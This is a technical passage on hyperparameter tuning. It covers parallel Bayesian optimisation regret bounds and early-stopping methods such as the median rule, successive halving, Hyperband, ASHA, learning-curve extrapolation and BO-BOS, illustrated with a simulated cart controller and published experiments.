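Much of the theory measures cumulative regret, which adds up how far every setting tried falls short of the best one. Older bounds for parallel Thompson sampling grew by a factor of up to about $\sqrt{Q}$ when $Q$ trials were pending. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that with noisy scores the pending trials only add a separate term. For $T$ trials, $d$ parameters and a very smooth function, their bound is of order

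$$Q(\ln Q)^{d+1} + \sqrt{T(\ln T)^{2d+3}}.$$

The second term is the same as for a search without parallel trials, and it dominates when $T$ is much larger than $Q$. With four parameters and 1,000 trials, both terms are too large to put a useful limit on the loss, so the bound shows only how the loss grows.

The proof divides trials according to the surrogate's uncertainty $s$ at the chosen setting. If the noise in a trial's score has standard deviation $\lambda$ and

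$$s < \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{Q}},$$

then even $Q$ pending trials at that very setting would reduce the variance of its prediction by less than half. Not knowing their scores matters little. Only a limited number of trials can have greater uncertainty than this, and they account for the extra term.

On the cart, the threshold is 2.9 points with single-episode trials and 49 pending, and 1.5 points with 20-episode trials and nine pending. More accurate trials give the optimiser more information, so it gains more by waiting for them.

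Without noise, Takeno and Iwazaki obtained much lower bounds on cumulative regret, but in this setting the number of pending trials multiplies the bound instead of only adding to it. They note that even an improved analysis along these lines would bound simple regret at the same rate as a sequential search with only $T/Q$ trials, so the guarantee would show no benefit from the other trials in each wave. This is an upper bound, and whether a better one exists is an open question.

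Their experiments suggest a smaller loss. They ran Thompson sampling with 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pending trials on functions of three parameters, with 16 searches per case. Pending trials increased cumulative regret only mildly, especially when there were four or fewer. In the noise-free searches where they compared the growth of regret with the theory, the number of pending trials also mattered less than the bound suggests.

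Simple regret is the more relevant measure for a tuner. Sugiura and colleagues derived a bound on it that depends on the number of trials but not on how many run at once. The bound requires the placeholders to be random draws. If the surrogate's assumptions are correct, a mixture of real scores and such draws has the same distribution as a complete set of real scores, so the optimiser chooses as well, on average, as it would with complete data. The bound does not prove that a parallel search does as well as a sequential one with the same number of trials. Sugiura and colleagues suspect that it is loose when few trials run at once, so a sequential search could do better than the bound implies.

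A weak selection method can still perform poorly when batches are large. Song and colleagues compared Vizier with two other Bayesian optimisers, Ax and HEBO, at several batch sizes. As the batches grew, Vizier kept its advantage over random search, while HEBO fell behind. Song and colleagues attribute this to Vizier's extra exploration. They measured each method relative to Vizier, so the comparison does not show how much Vizier's own performance dropped.

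### How few waves are enough?

Sometimes the number of waves is the main limit. For example, a shared computer may start jobs only overnight, so each update takes a day no matter how many trials run.

Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, showed that very few waves can be enough if they grow. In each wave, their method repeatedly chooses the setting where the surrogate is most uncertain. This requires no scores, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends only on where the trials are. At the end of the wave, it drops every setting whose optimistic estimate is below the best pessimistic estimate, and the next wave explores what remains. With $T$ trials in total, the size of wave $i$ is

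$$N_i = \left\lceil \sqrt{T N_{i-1}} \right\rceil, \qquad N_0 = 1,$$

until the trials run out. For 1,000 trials, this gives four waves of 32, 179, 424 and 365. A million trials would take only five. The waves can grow because each one removes more of the bad settings, so later trials lose less on average. The resulting bound on cumulative regret is close to the best possible even for a fully sequential search.

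In *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) found the smallest number of waves that achieves this rate for large $T$. Harder problems, with rougher functions or more parameters, need fewer, larger waves, because a small wave gives the optimiser too little information to justify an update. With four parameters and the fairly smooth type of surrogate that Vizier uses, their formula gives waves of 126, 538 and 336 trials. They also proved that adjusting the sizes during the search brings essentially no improvement in the worst case.

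Li and Scarlett ran experiments with three, four and six waves on two functions of two parameters, with 1,000 evaluations and ten searches per method. Fewer waves tended to give higher cumulative regret, though the results were often close. A sequential method generally did best. Waves of equal size did much worse than growing ones, although the gap narrowed as the number of waves increased.

Part of this disadvantage comes from measuring cumulative regret, because a large first wave tries many bad settings and each one adds to the total. In a simulator, a bad trial does no more harm than a good one, and only the final policy matters. The case for starting small is stronger on a real machine, where bad controllers can cause damage. If the 50 cart simulators are available throughout, there is little reason to limit the search to four waves. With single-episode trials, the growing waves would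 take 22 episode-lengths, while equal waves of 50 would take 20 and allow 19 updates.

### When parallel trials lose little

Random search loses nothing when trials run in parallel, because it doesn't use earlier scores to choose settings. The same is true of the initial settings in Bayesian optimisation, which are chosen before the first surrogate is fitted.

An evolution strategy draws a whole group of candidates before it needs any of their scores, so running them in parallel loses nothing until there are more machines than the group can use. With the cart's default group of eight and one episode per candidate, 42 of the 50 machines would be idle. Enlarging the group to 50 would use them all but cut the number of generations from 125 to 20.

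Running trials in parallel also loses little when noise is high, because one more episode barely changes the surrogate and the next choice would probably be much the same without it. The loss is greatest when scores are accurate, the surrogate is still uncertain, and the total number of trials is only a few times the number of machines, because each result could then redirect much of the remaining search.

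### Hundreds or thousands of evaluations at once

With very large waves, choosing the settings can become the bottleneck. Binois, Collier and Ozik (2023), in *A portfolio approach to massively parallel Bayesian optimization*, faced this problem when fitting a simulation of COVID-19 in Chicago to hospital and death records. Each run took about ten minutes and was very noisy, and a supercomputer could do hundreds of runs at a time. Scoring one candidate group of about 100 settings with existing criteria took seconds or more, and a search has to score many groups.

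Their method treats the choice as an investment problem:

1. It finds settings that offer the best compromises between a good prediction and high uncertainty, so that no other setting is better on both counts.
2. It assigns each of them an expected return, based on how good a compromise it offers, and calculates how much the returns overlap.
3. It finds the portfolio with the highest ratio of expected return to risk, which favours a varied selection.
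4. It divides the evaluations in proportion to the portfolio's weights, so a setting with a large weight gets several repeats.

When scores are noisy, the method also accounts for how much another evaluation would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty. Its computation doesn't grow with the size of the wave, because a larger wave can repeat the same settings more times.

Binois and colleagues tested the method on noisy functions of two and six parameters, running 40 searches on each. It was orders of magnitude faster than their versions of Thompson sampling and approximate joint expected improvement. After the same number of waves, its estimated best settings were better on the two-parameter function and about as good on the six-parameter one. Fewer than 20 percent of its evaluations were at distinct settings, which also made the surrogate faster to fit.

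They then tuned a 12-parameter lunar-lander controller with 2,000 evaluations in waves of 100, averaging 100 episodes per evaluation. The search took five hours, while approximate joint expected improvement had not finished after 24 hours. The surrogate predicted a score of −205 for the best controller, where lower is better, compared with −101 for a hand-designed one. This was a single search, and the −205 was not measured on new test episodes.

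For the epidemic model, the search used stored simulation results and waves of up to 2,500 trials. It approached the reference solutions faster than random search in five repeated searches. Random search was the only comparison at that size, so the test does not show how much smaller waves and more updates would have helped.

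## How do stopping rules that compare trials with one another work?

Running trials in parallel shortens a search, but a poor setting still uses its full share of the budget unless a stopping rule ends its trial early. The simplest rules compare a trial's scores with those of other trials at the same point and end the trial if it is behind, without modelling the learning curve.

### The median rule

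Golovin and colleagues include such a rule in Google's tuning service. When higher scores are better, it stops a running trial at step $s$ if

$$\max_{i \le s} y_i \;<\; \operatorname{median}_j \left( \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} y_i^{(j)} \right),$$

where $y_i$ is the trial's score at step $i$ and $j$ runs over the completed trials. The left side is the trial's best score so far. The right side is the median of the completed trials' running averages up to the same step.

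| Trial | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, completed | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 2, completed | 10 | 30 | 50 | 54 |
| 3, completed | 40 | 60 | 65 | 67 |
| Median of their running averages | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 4, running | 25 | 35 | 33 | |
| 5, running | 12 | (28) | (45) | (85) |

Trial 4 passes the first two checks and stops at step 3, where its best score of 35 is below 40. Trial 5 stops at step 1, so it never produces the scores in brackets. The last of these would have been the best score in the table.

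The rule is lenient on rising curves because the running averages include the low scores from the start of training. At step 2, trial 4 has 35 points, below the median of the completed trials' latest scores (40) but above the median of their running averages (30).

Trial 5 shows why software adds a warm-up. In the current code of Ray, an open-source library with tuning tools, the rule can stop a trial only after a grace period and only when at least three other trials have scores. The comparison group includes every trial that has reached the same point, even if it is still running or has already been stopped.

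Ray also starts the running averages at the end of the grace period, which makes the first check stricter than in the original formula. Suppose the first check comes at step 3. With the original averages, trial 5 continues because 45 is more than 40. In Ray's version, the averages at step 3 include only the step-3 scores, so their median is 60 and trial 5 stops. On rising curves, a longer grace period therefore gives a trial more time but also requires a higher score to pass the first check.

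Golovin and colleagues tested the median rule on several problems, including an image classifier with 16 parameters to tune and a language model with 12. With the rule, random search ran two to three times as fast and always found the best trial. When they replayed a large set of completed trials in random order, the rule almost never stopped the one that ended up best. The *Early Stopping* guide for OSS Vizier, the open-source version of the service, gives a much milder rule as an example, which stops a trial only if its 50th measurement is in the bottom 10 percent.

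### Successive halving

The median rule doesn't control how many trials survive. Successive halving does, by eliminating a fixed fraction in each round:

1. Draw $n$ settings at random and run each for $r$ units, which can be episodes, training steps or passes through a dataset.
2. Rank the settings by score and keep the best $1/\eta$ of them, where $\eta$ is the reduction factor.
3. Multiply the units per setting by $\eta$ and repeat until the survivors have run for the maximum length, $R$.

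Each round is called a rung. The table shows an example with nine settings, A to I, where $\eta = 3$, $r = 1$ and $R = 9$.

| Rung | Units per setting | Scores | Kept | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A 27, B 12, C 20, D 52, E 38, F 44, G 49, H 31, I 35 | D, F, G | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | D 60, F 66, G 71 | G | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | G 83 | G | 9 |

Every rung uses the same total number of units, because the number of settings falls by the same factor as the units per setting rise. The search uses 27 units, compared with 81 for running all nine settings to the end. If the survivors can resume where they left off, it uses 21.

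Karnin and colleagues proposed the algorithm in 2013 for arms with noisy rewards. Jamieson and Talwalkar extended the analysis to learning curves in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). Their version divides a total budget $B$ equally among the rounds and halves the number of settings after each one. A tuner who doesn't know what budget the problem needs can start with a small one and double it after each complete search. In the worst case, this uses twice the budget that would have been enough.

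With the cart's budget of 1,000 episodes, a search with $\eta = 3$ can start with 243 controllers at one episode each. It then keeps 81, 27, 9 and finally 3 controllers, and raises their totals to 3, 9, 27 and 81 episodes. This takes 891 episodes. An even split would give each of the 243 controllers only four episodes.

### Hyperband: several degrees of aggressiveness

The user still has to choose $r$, the number of units each setting gets before the first elimination. Franceschi and colleagues explain that if $r$ is too small, the rule may discard good settings because their early scores are unreliable, and if $r$ is too large, the rule has little advantage over random search. The right value depends on how soon the rankings settle, which the user usually doesn't know before the search.

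Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, avoid the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting lengths. Each run is called a bracket, and all brackets have roughly the same budget. With $k$ eliminations in a bracket and $K = \log_\eta R$ as the largest possible number, the bracket starts with

$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{K+1}{k+1}\,\eta^k \right\rceil \text{ settings at } R\,\eta^{-k} \text{ units each.}$$

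*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses $R = 81$ and $\eta = 3$ as its example, which gives five brackets.

| Units at the start | Settings at the start | Settings in later rounds | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 405 |
| 3 | 34 | 11, 3, 1 | 363 |
| 9 | 15 | 5, 1 | 351 |
| 27 | 8 | 2 | 378 |
| 81 | 5 | | 405 |

If settings restart at each stage instead of resuming, the five brackets test 143 settings in 1,902 units. Random search could run 23 settings to the end on the same budget. The last bracket is a small random search, so some settings always run to full length whatever their early scores. The tradeoff is that only 21 percent of the units go to the most aggressive bracket, even if that bracket would have been best.

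Li and colleagues reported more than tenfold speed-ups for Hyperband over popular Bayesian optimisers on a variety of learning problems. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) refines Hyperband by starting from prior beliefs about which settings are good and ending a bracket once it has used enough budget. On LCBench, a collection of tuning problems for small neural networks, this saved a substantial part of Hyperband's budget without worsening the results.

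### ASHA: promotion without waiting

On several machines, successive halving has to wait for every score in a rung before it can identify the best third, so one slow trial delays the whole search. Suppose nine machines test nine settings, and a full training run of nine units takes one hour. The three rungs take 1/9, 3/9 and 9/9 of an hour, or 13/9 hours in total. Only three machines have work in the second rung and only one in the third, so the machines are idle 77 percent of the time.

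In *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), the solution is the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, or ASHA. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA does the following:

1. It looks through the rungs from the top down for a setting that is currently in the best $1/\eta$ of its rung and has not yet moved up.
2. If it finds one, it promotes that setting to the next rung.
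3. Otherwise, it starts a new random setting on the bottom rung.

The bottom rung keeps growing, so the user doesn't have to fix the number of settings beforehand, and no machine waits for a rung to finish.

ASHA sometimes promotes the wrong setting. If the first-rung scores in the example arrive in alphabetical order, A is the best of the first three and moves up with 27 points, although it ends up seventh out of nine. D, F and G follow as their scores come in, so ASHA promotes four settings instead of three. The mistake wastes some training, but it doesn't exclude a better setting, because ASHA recalculates the cutoff after every new score.

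Li and colleagues estimate that about $\sqrt{n}$ of the first $n$ settings are wrongly promoted from the bottom rung. With 1,000 settings and $\eta = 4$, there would be about 32 wrong promotions and 250 correct ones. The fraction of settings wrongly promoted shrinks as the search grows, because the cutoff computed from the scores so far approaches its final value. Li and colleagues expect later rungs to behave similarly, although the settings there are no longer independent random draws.

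With nine machines, ASHA can finish a setting in 13/9 of the time a full training run takes, or in the time of one full run if training resumes from saved checkpoints. Li and colleagues compare this with running a separate copy of successive halving on each machine, which takes as long as three full runs because each rung takes as long as one. A synchronous search that shares each rung among the nine machines also needs only 13/9 of a full run's time in the ideal case. ASHA improves on that scheme by keeping all the machines busy and not waiting for slow trials.

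Li and colleagues ran both versions on 25 simulated machines with $\eta = 4$, stretching the training times at random and making some jobs fail. When training times varied widely, ASHA trained many more settings to the end. It also finished its first setting much sooner when slow trials and failures were both common.

Some software uses a simpler version that stops trials instead of promoting them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes it as letting a trial continue past a checkpoint only if its score is in the best $1/\eta$ of the scores recorded there so far. This version doesn't need to pause and resume trials, but it can't resume a trial that it stopped by mistake. If G reached the first checkpoint when only D had a score there, G would be stopped permanently, whereas ASHA would promote it later.

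### Experiments with 1 to 500 machines

Li and colleagues first compared the methods on one machine, using two tuning problems for image classifiers. Waiting made little difference, and ASHA and ordinary successive halving performed similarly. Both were competitive with BOHB, which uses successive halving but draws new settings from a model of the earlier results.

With 25 machines, ASHA found a good setting for the first problem about ten times as fast as with one machine. That problem was fairly easy, and even a sequential search needed only a few hundred settings. On the second problem, the time fell from about 700 minutes to under 25, a speed-up at least as large as the number of machines.

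ASHA was 1.5 times as fast as the synchronous methods on the first problem, although BOHB's final setting was slightly better. ASHA clearly outperformed both synchronous methods on the second problem. Full training runs on that problem took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes, so the synchronous methods often had to wait for slow runs to finish.

The largest experiment tuned nine parameters of a language model on 500 machines and repeated the search five times. ASHA found a good setting in about the time one full training run takes. It reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) below 80 about three times as fast as Google's Vizier. The best model ASHA found had a perplexity of 76.6, compared with 78.4 for the published model that inspired the search.

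The comparison with Vizier was not entirely even. A bug in the code meant that Vizier ran without early stopping, so every trial it started ran to full length. Some settings also produced perplexities orders of magnitude above the average, which distorted Vizier's surrogate even after Li and colleagues capped the values at 1,000. ASHA uses only ranks, so the size of these extreme values does not affect it. The experiment shows that ASHA works at this scale, but it is weaker evidence of how ASHA compares with a surrogate that also stops trials early.

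Based on these results, Li and colleagues recommend aggressive defaults: $\eta = 4$, a first elimination after 1/256 of full training, and two less aggressive brackets as a safeguard. About 70 percent of all settings go to the most aggressive bracket.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ASHA routinely. *Deep-learning surrogate model for rapid quantum-noise computation in dual-pump fiber-optic phase-sensitive amplifiers* (2026) used it to stop trials early in a search of 100 settings, each trained for at most 500 epochs (passes through the training data). The grace period was 75 epochs and the reduction factor was three, which puts the checkpoints at 75 and 225 epochs. If exactly a third of the trials passed each checkpoint, the search would take about 15,500 epochs instead of 50,000.

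Recent comparisons are less favourable than the early ones. Benjamins, Graf and colleagues (2025) used the *carps* framework to run many optimisers 20 times each on representative sets of tasks, including tasks that allow shortened trials. Within each type of task, many optimisers did not differ significantly. Benjamins and colleagues note that methods like ASHA reach their full potential only in parallel runs, which *carps* does not yet support.

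Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tuned two parameters of DPO, a method for fine-tuning language models on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained models of five sizes, fitted four surrogates to the stored results, and simulated 25 searches per search method on each surrogate. Each search had two machines and a budget of about 16 full training runs. The table shows each search method's gain over random search in average standardised score, as a range across the four surrogates.

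| Method | Stops trials early? | Gain over random search | Surrogates with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | No | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4 of 4 |
| TPE | No | 0.04 to 0.09 | 3 of 4 |
| BOHB | Yes | 0.03 to 0.10 | 3 of 4 |
| ASHA | Yes | 0.01 to 0.08 | 2 of 4 |

CQR and TPE use earlier results to choose new settings but run every trial to the end. They did about as well as, or better than, the methods with early stopping, probably for two reasons. With only two parameters, a model needs few trials to find the good region, so trying many more settings helps less. Also, no trial was stopped before step 400, so even the worst trials used about a fifth of a full run. With a budget of about two full runs, no method differed detectably from random search.

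Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, compared ASHA and random search with two methods that predict how each learning curve will continue. They ran 20 searches of 1,000 steps on each of 87 tasks. Both prediction methods had lower average regret than random search on all three collections of tasks, and ASHA came closest to them on one. One advantage of the prediction methods is that they can return to a trial that started badly.

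A rule fitted to one problem can also use less computation than a general one. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) tunes a method for evolving neural networks. Stopping trials that missed a fixed score threshold after 3 of 17 generations reduced the computation for 180 trials by 42 percent and kept over 90 percent of the successful ones. This rule used 64 percent less computation than Hyperband, although Hyperband's best network was slightly better.

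These comparisons suggest that a small search with few parameters gains more from a model of the scores than from comparing trials alone. None of them tested ASHA on more than two machines, so the 2018 experiment is still the best evidence for using it on hundreds.

### How noise affects the comparisons

All these rules treat a trial's current score as a reliable measure of its setting. The median rule uses the best score so far, which is a serious weakness when a fixed controller reports single-episode scores. Suppose a cart controller's true value is 20 points below the median and the noise is also 20 points. If the first check comes after ten episodes, the controller has an 82 percent chance of having scored above the median at least once, in which case it also passes every later check. If the first check comes after one episode, a controller whose true value is 10 points above the median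 has a 31 percent chance of being stopped.

Reporting running averages helps only partly, because a trial's best average may be its first, which comes from a single lucky episode. Comparing the latest averages is safer.

Successive halving works better for fixed controllers if it compares their averages over all episodes so far. When one controller is 20 points better than another, the chance of ranking them wrongly falls from 24 percent with one episode each to 11 percent with three and 2 percent with nine. But most eliminations happen in the first round, when the averages are least accurate. If the noise is large compared with the differences between settings, the search should start with several episodes per setting.

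Later rungs don't remove the noise from a training run's random seed. A setting with a lucky seed scores well, moves up and continues the same run.

### When equal steps are not comparable

Successive halving works well only if the ranking of trials at one rung resembles their ranking at the last. Mahadik and colleagues found that the rank correlation between scores after about 30 percent of training and final scores was between 0.85 and 0.90 for their three smaller models, 0.76 for the second largest and 0.63 for the largest. They recommend using early scores to decide which trials to continue first, but not as a universal stopping rule.

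The comparison also depends on what counts as a step. By default, Ray's median rule compares trials after equal running times, so a trial on a slower machine looks worse than it is. Comparing trials after the same number of training steps avoids this, but if batch size is being tuned, equal steps mean different amounts of data. For a fixed controller, conditions at a given step should be equally difficult in every trial, so all trials should use the same random seeds in the same order.

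The score used to rank trials also matters. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO*, ran successive halving and Hyperband 1,000 times per configuration, ranking trials by their loss on either the training data or separate validation data. When the maximum training length was short, ranking by training loss usually led to better final models. With longer training, validation loss was better on some tasks and training loss on others. The searches with longer training also eliminated fewer trials per round, which may partly explain the change.

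If an optimiser chooses the settings and its proposals improve during the search, the median rule compares later trials with weaker early ones. The later trials then pass easily, so the rule saves less as the search proceeds. The tuner can limit this by comparing each trial only with recent ones.

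## How does a Bayesian rule decide to stop a trial?

A Bayesian rule uses a trial's scores so far to calculate the probability that its final score will beat the incumbent's, and stops the trial if that probability is too low. This is meant to avoid a problem with rules that compare trials at the same step, which can end a trial that is behind but still improving quickly. A Bayesian rule needs a model that predicts the rest of the learning curve and a threshold below which the probability is too low.

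The phrase "Bayesian early stopping" also has an unrelated meaning. In *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization*, Zhang and Chen (2026) simulate many possible continuations of a search and train a neural network on them to choose the next setting. They use the phrase for a rule that ends a simulated search once the next step's expected improvement falls below a threshold. The rule saves computation inside the optimiser and never ends a real trial.

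### Extrapolating a learning curve

Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a stopping rule of this kind for training runs. Most learning curves rise quickly and then level off, but no single formula fits them all. Domhan and colleagues therefore combined 11 formulas from the literature into one model of the score at step $t$:

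$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{11} w_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon.$$

One of the 11 is the power law $c - a\,t^{-\alpha}$, which approaches a final level $c$ at a speed that depends on $\alpha$. The weights $w_k$ must be positive, and the model excludes curves that end lower than they started.

Many different curves can pass close to the same early scores, so fitting only the best one would hide the uncertainty. Domhan and colleagues instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method, to draw many curves that are plausible given the scores so far. If sampled curve $i$ ends at $f^{(i)}$ and has noise $\sigma_i$, the probability of beating the incumbent's score $\hat y$ is approximately the average over $S$ samples:

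$$P(\text{final score} > \hat y) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat y - f^{(i)}}{\sigma_i}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The trial continues only if this probability is above 5 percent.

Suppose the incumbent scored 95 points and the model predicts a final score of 80 for the current trial. If the uncertainty is 10 points, the trial has a 6.7 percent chance of beating the incumbent and continues. If later scores leave the prediction at 80 but reduce the uncertainty to 5 points, the chance falls to 0.1 percent and the trial stops. A trial with few scores is therefore harder to stop, as long as the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

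When the rule stops a trial, the optimiser receives the predicted final score, because the last observed score would make every stopped setting look worse than it is. But a wrong prediction then enters the surrogate as if it were a real result.

Domhan and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers with up to 52 parameters to tune, checking each trial every 30 epochs. In searches of 100 networks, it reduced the average search time from 40 to 18 hours. On a simpler problem with 500 networks per search, searches with the rule took about 60 percent as long to reach the same error. With small convolutional networks, they took about half as long to reach the same validation error. The best settings found with the rule also had lower test errors (17.2 compared with 17.5 percent on one dataset, 41.9 compared with 42.2 percent on another). The rule therefore did no visible harm, but these differences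 are too small to show that stopping improves the result.

### Pretrained curve predictors

MCMC is slow. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measured about 54 seconds per prediction with the original sampling settings and over 100 seconds with the most accurate ones. The paper's alternative, LC-PFN, is a neural network trained on 10 million artificial learning curves to predict the distribution of later scores from the beginning of a curve. Training took about eight hours but only had to be done once. Each prediction then took less than a tenth of a second and was more accurate than MCMC's on artificial curves of the same kind.

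At this speed, the tuner can check a trial after every epoch. Adriaensen and colleagues applied the same 5 percent rule to recorded curves from 53 tasks. They ran the search on each task with a budget of 20 full training runs and 40 random orders of the settings. The search was two to six times as fast as training every network to the end on 45 tasks, and up to twice as fast on five others. Checking after every epoch did better on average than checking only four times, even though the earliest predictions are the least reliable.

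The rule failed on the remaining three tasks, all from one collection of image classifiers, probably because the learning curves in this collection have an inflection point and the artificial curves used to train the predictor did not. A pretrained predictor can make confident but wrong predictions when real curves differ from those it was trained on.

*In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FT-PFN, a later predictor that also covers curves that stall or collapse partway. It uses the settings and partial curves of all trials together, so one trial's scores improve the predictions for similar settings. To create its training data, a neural network with random weights turns each setting into the parameters of a curve, which gives similar settings similar curves. FT-PFN is 10 to 100 times as fast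 as earlier neural surrogates that need refitting during the search. Rakotoarison and colleagues use it to choose which trial to run for one more step, so unpromising trials pause instead of ending.

ICICLE, the 2026 predictor by Fredsgaard and colleagues, gives results similar to FT-PFN's with 1.28 million network weights instead of 14.7 million. It accepts up to 128 tuned parameters instead of 10, and its artificial curves include occasional extreme noise and sudden divergence. Fredsgaard and colleagues also ran it on 42 reinforcement learning tuning problems, but they averaged scores over ten training runs per setting, so a tuner who trains each setting once has much noisier curves to extrapolate.

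A fixed threshold of 5 percent doesn't account for how much computation the trial has left, however good the prediction is. A 4 percent chance of a new incumbent is worth one more epoch, but perhaps not 200 more.

### BO-BOS: declare failure, declare success or continue

*Bayesian Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2019) assigns a loss to each possible mistake and to each further epoch. Its method, BO-BOS, chooses one of three actions after every epoch.

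| Action | Loss |
|---|---|
| Declare failure: the trial would not beat the incumbent | $K_1$ if it would have |
| Declare success: the trial would beat the incumbent | $K_2$ if it would not have |
| Continue for one more epoch | $c$, plus the loss from whatever happens next |

Let $p_n$ be the probability, after $n$ epochs, that the trial would beat the incumbent at its full length of $N$ epochs. The smallest expected loss is then

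$$\rho_n = \min\big\{K_1 p_n,\;\; K_2(1-p_n),\;\; c + \mathbb{E}[\rho_{n+1}]\big\},$$

without the last option at epoch $N$. Only a declaration of failure can end the trial. After a declaration of success, training continues anyway, because the optimiser wants the actual score.

Dai and colleagues start with $K_1 = 100$, $K_2 = 99$ and $c = 1$. Suppose that only the last epoch provides any new information, and that it settles whether the trial wins. Continuing then adds a loss of 1 per remaining epoch and leads to no mistake. With 42 epochs left, declaring failure is the best action if $100p$ is below 42, so a trial stops even with a 40 percent chance of winning. With ten epochs left, it stops only if its chance is below 10 percent. In real training, information arrives gradually, so a trial can continue for a few epochs and then stop. This makes continuing more attractive and lowers the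 thresholds, but they still depend on how much training remains.

The recursion defines each loss in terms of the next epoch's, so the natural way to solve it is backwards from the last epoch. This is backward induction. The supplement to *Bayesian Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimal Stopping* describes an approximate version for trials of up to 50 epochs:

1. Train the setting for eight epochs and fit a Gaussian process that favours exponentially decaying errors.
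2. Simulate 100,000 possible continuations of the curve.
3. At each epoch, divide the possible values of the trial's average error so far into 100 intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
4. For each cell at the last epoch, estimate $p$ as the share of simulated curves ending there that beat the incumbent. Record the smaller of the two expected losses.
5. Go back one epoch at a time. For each cell, average the losses recorded in the next cells that its curves reach and add $c$. Compare the result with the losses from declaring failure or success, and record the best action.

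The result is a table of actions. After each real epoch, the tuner calculates the trial's average error so far and looks up what to do. The table depends on the incumbent and on the trial's first eight scores, so every trial needs a new one.

### When the long-run guarantee survives

BO-BOS chooses its settings with GP-UCB, a Bayesian optimiser that always tries the setting with the highest optimistic estimate. Under standard assumptions, the simple regret of GP-UCB goes to zero as the number of trials grows. Early stopping could break this guarantee by ending the best setting's trial too soon. Dai and colleagues use two measures to preserve the guarantee.

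One is an additional condition for stopping. A trial ends only if the rule declares failure and

$$s(\theta, N) \le \kappa\, s(\theta, n),$$

where $s(\theta, n)$ is the surrogate's uncertainty about the score of setting $\theta$ after $n$ epochs. If the full-length score is much more uncertain than the current one, the trial continues. In their first experiment, Dai and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 2.

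The other measure is to raise $K_1$, the penalty for a wrong declaration of failure, during the search. If declaring failure is the best action, its expected loss can't exceed that of continuing for one epoch and then declaring success, which is at most $c + K_2$. Therefore $K_1 p \le K_2 + c$, or

$$p \le \frac{K_2 + c}{K_1}.$$

With the starting values, this bound is 100 percent and so has no effect. Once $K_1$ reaches 2,000, a stopped trial has at most a 5 percent chance of being a winner, if the model is right.

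Dai and colleagues prove that expected simple regret goes to zero if $K_1$ starts at $K_2 + c$ or higher, keeps rising, and becomes infinite after a finite number of trials. Once $K_1$ is infinite, the rule never stops a trial, so the guarantee depends on early stopping eventually ending. Their experiments didn't meet this condition exactly. Most divided $K_1$ by 0.95 after each trial, which raises it to about 265 by the 20th trial and 1,235 by the 50th but never to infinity. They also left out a correction for noise in the incumbent's score. The theorem assumes an exact solution of the recursion.

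Raising $K_1$ still makes sense in a short search. In the simplified case with 42 epochs left, the stopping threshold falls from 42 percent in the first trial to 16 percent in the 20th and 3.4 percent in the 50th. The search tries many settings briefly at first, then stops trials less readily once the incumbent is hard to beat.

Both the predictions and the proof assume that a setting's true score never falls with further training. This is reasonable for a classifier's accuracy, and it holds for the total reward within an episode if no reward is negative. The assumption is poor for many reinforcement learning runs, where a policy can get worse during training. The running average of a fixed controller has no trend for the exponential model to extrapolate.

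### Experiments with BO-BOS

In the simplest test, Dai and colleagues tuned three parameters of a classifier for handwritten digits, with ten searches per method. They compared four schedules for $K_1$. Dividing it by 0.89, 0.95 or 0.99 after each trial gave similar results, all better than GP-UCB without early stopping. Keeping it constant gave fast progress at first but the worst final setting of all. With $K_1$ constant, the rule stopped more and more trials as the incumbent improved, and hardly ever ran a promising setting to the end.

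They then tuned six parameters of convolutional networks on two image datasets, with 30 searches per method, and included the optimiser's own calculations in the running time. BO-BOS was the most efficient method on both datasets. Hyperband improved quickly but ended with worse settings than BO-BOS or GP-UCB.

GP-UCB with the curve prediction of Domhan and colleagues did only about as well as plain GP-UCB, whereas curve prediction gave a twofold speed-up in the 2015 experiments. Dai and colleagues suspect that treating predicted final scores as real observations made the surrogate less accurate, which cancelled out the time saved. The two studies used different optimisers, so the speed-up from curve prediction may depend on how the optimiser handles predicted scores.

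A third test tuned a linear policy with 16 parameters to make a simulated swimming robot move forward as fast as possible. Each evaluation averaged five episodes of 1,000 steps. Dai and colleagues treated every 20 steps as one "epoch", so the curve was the reward accumulated within an episode. That total doesn't level off like a learning curve, and BO-BOS performed poorly on it. They therefore discounted later rewards, which flattens the curve, and used the discounted total as the objective.

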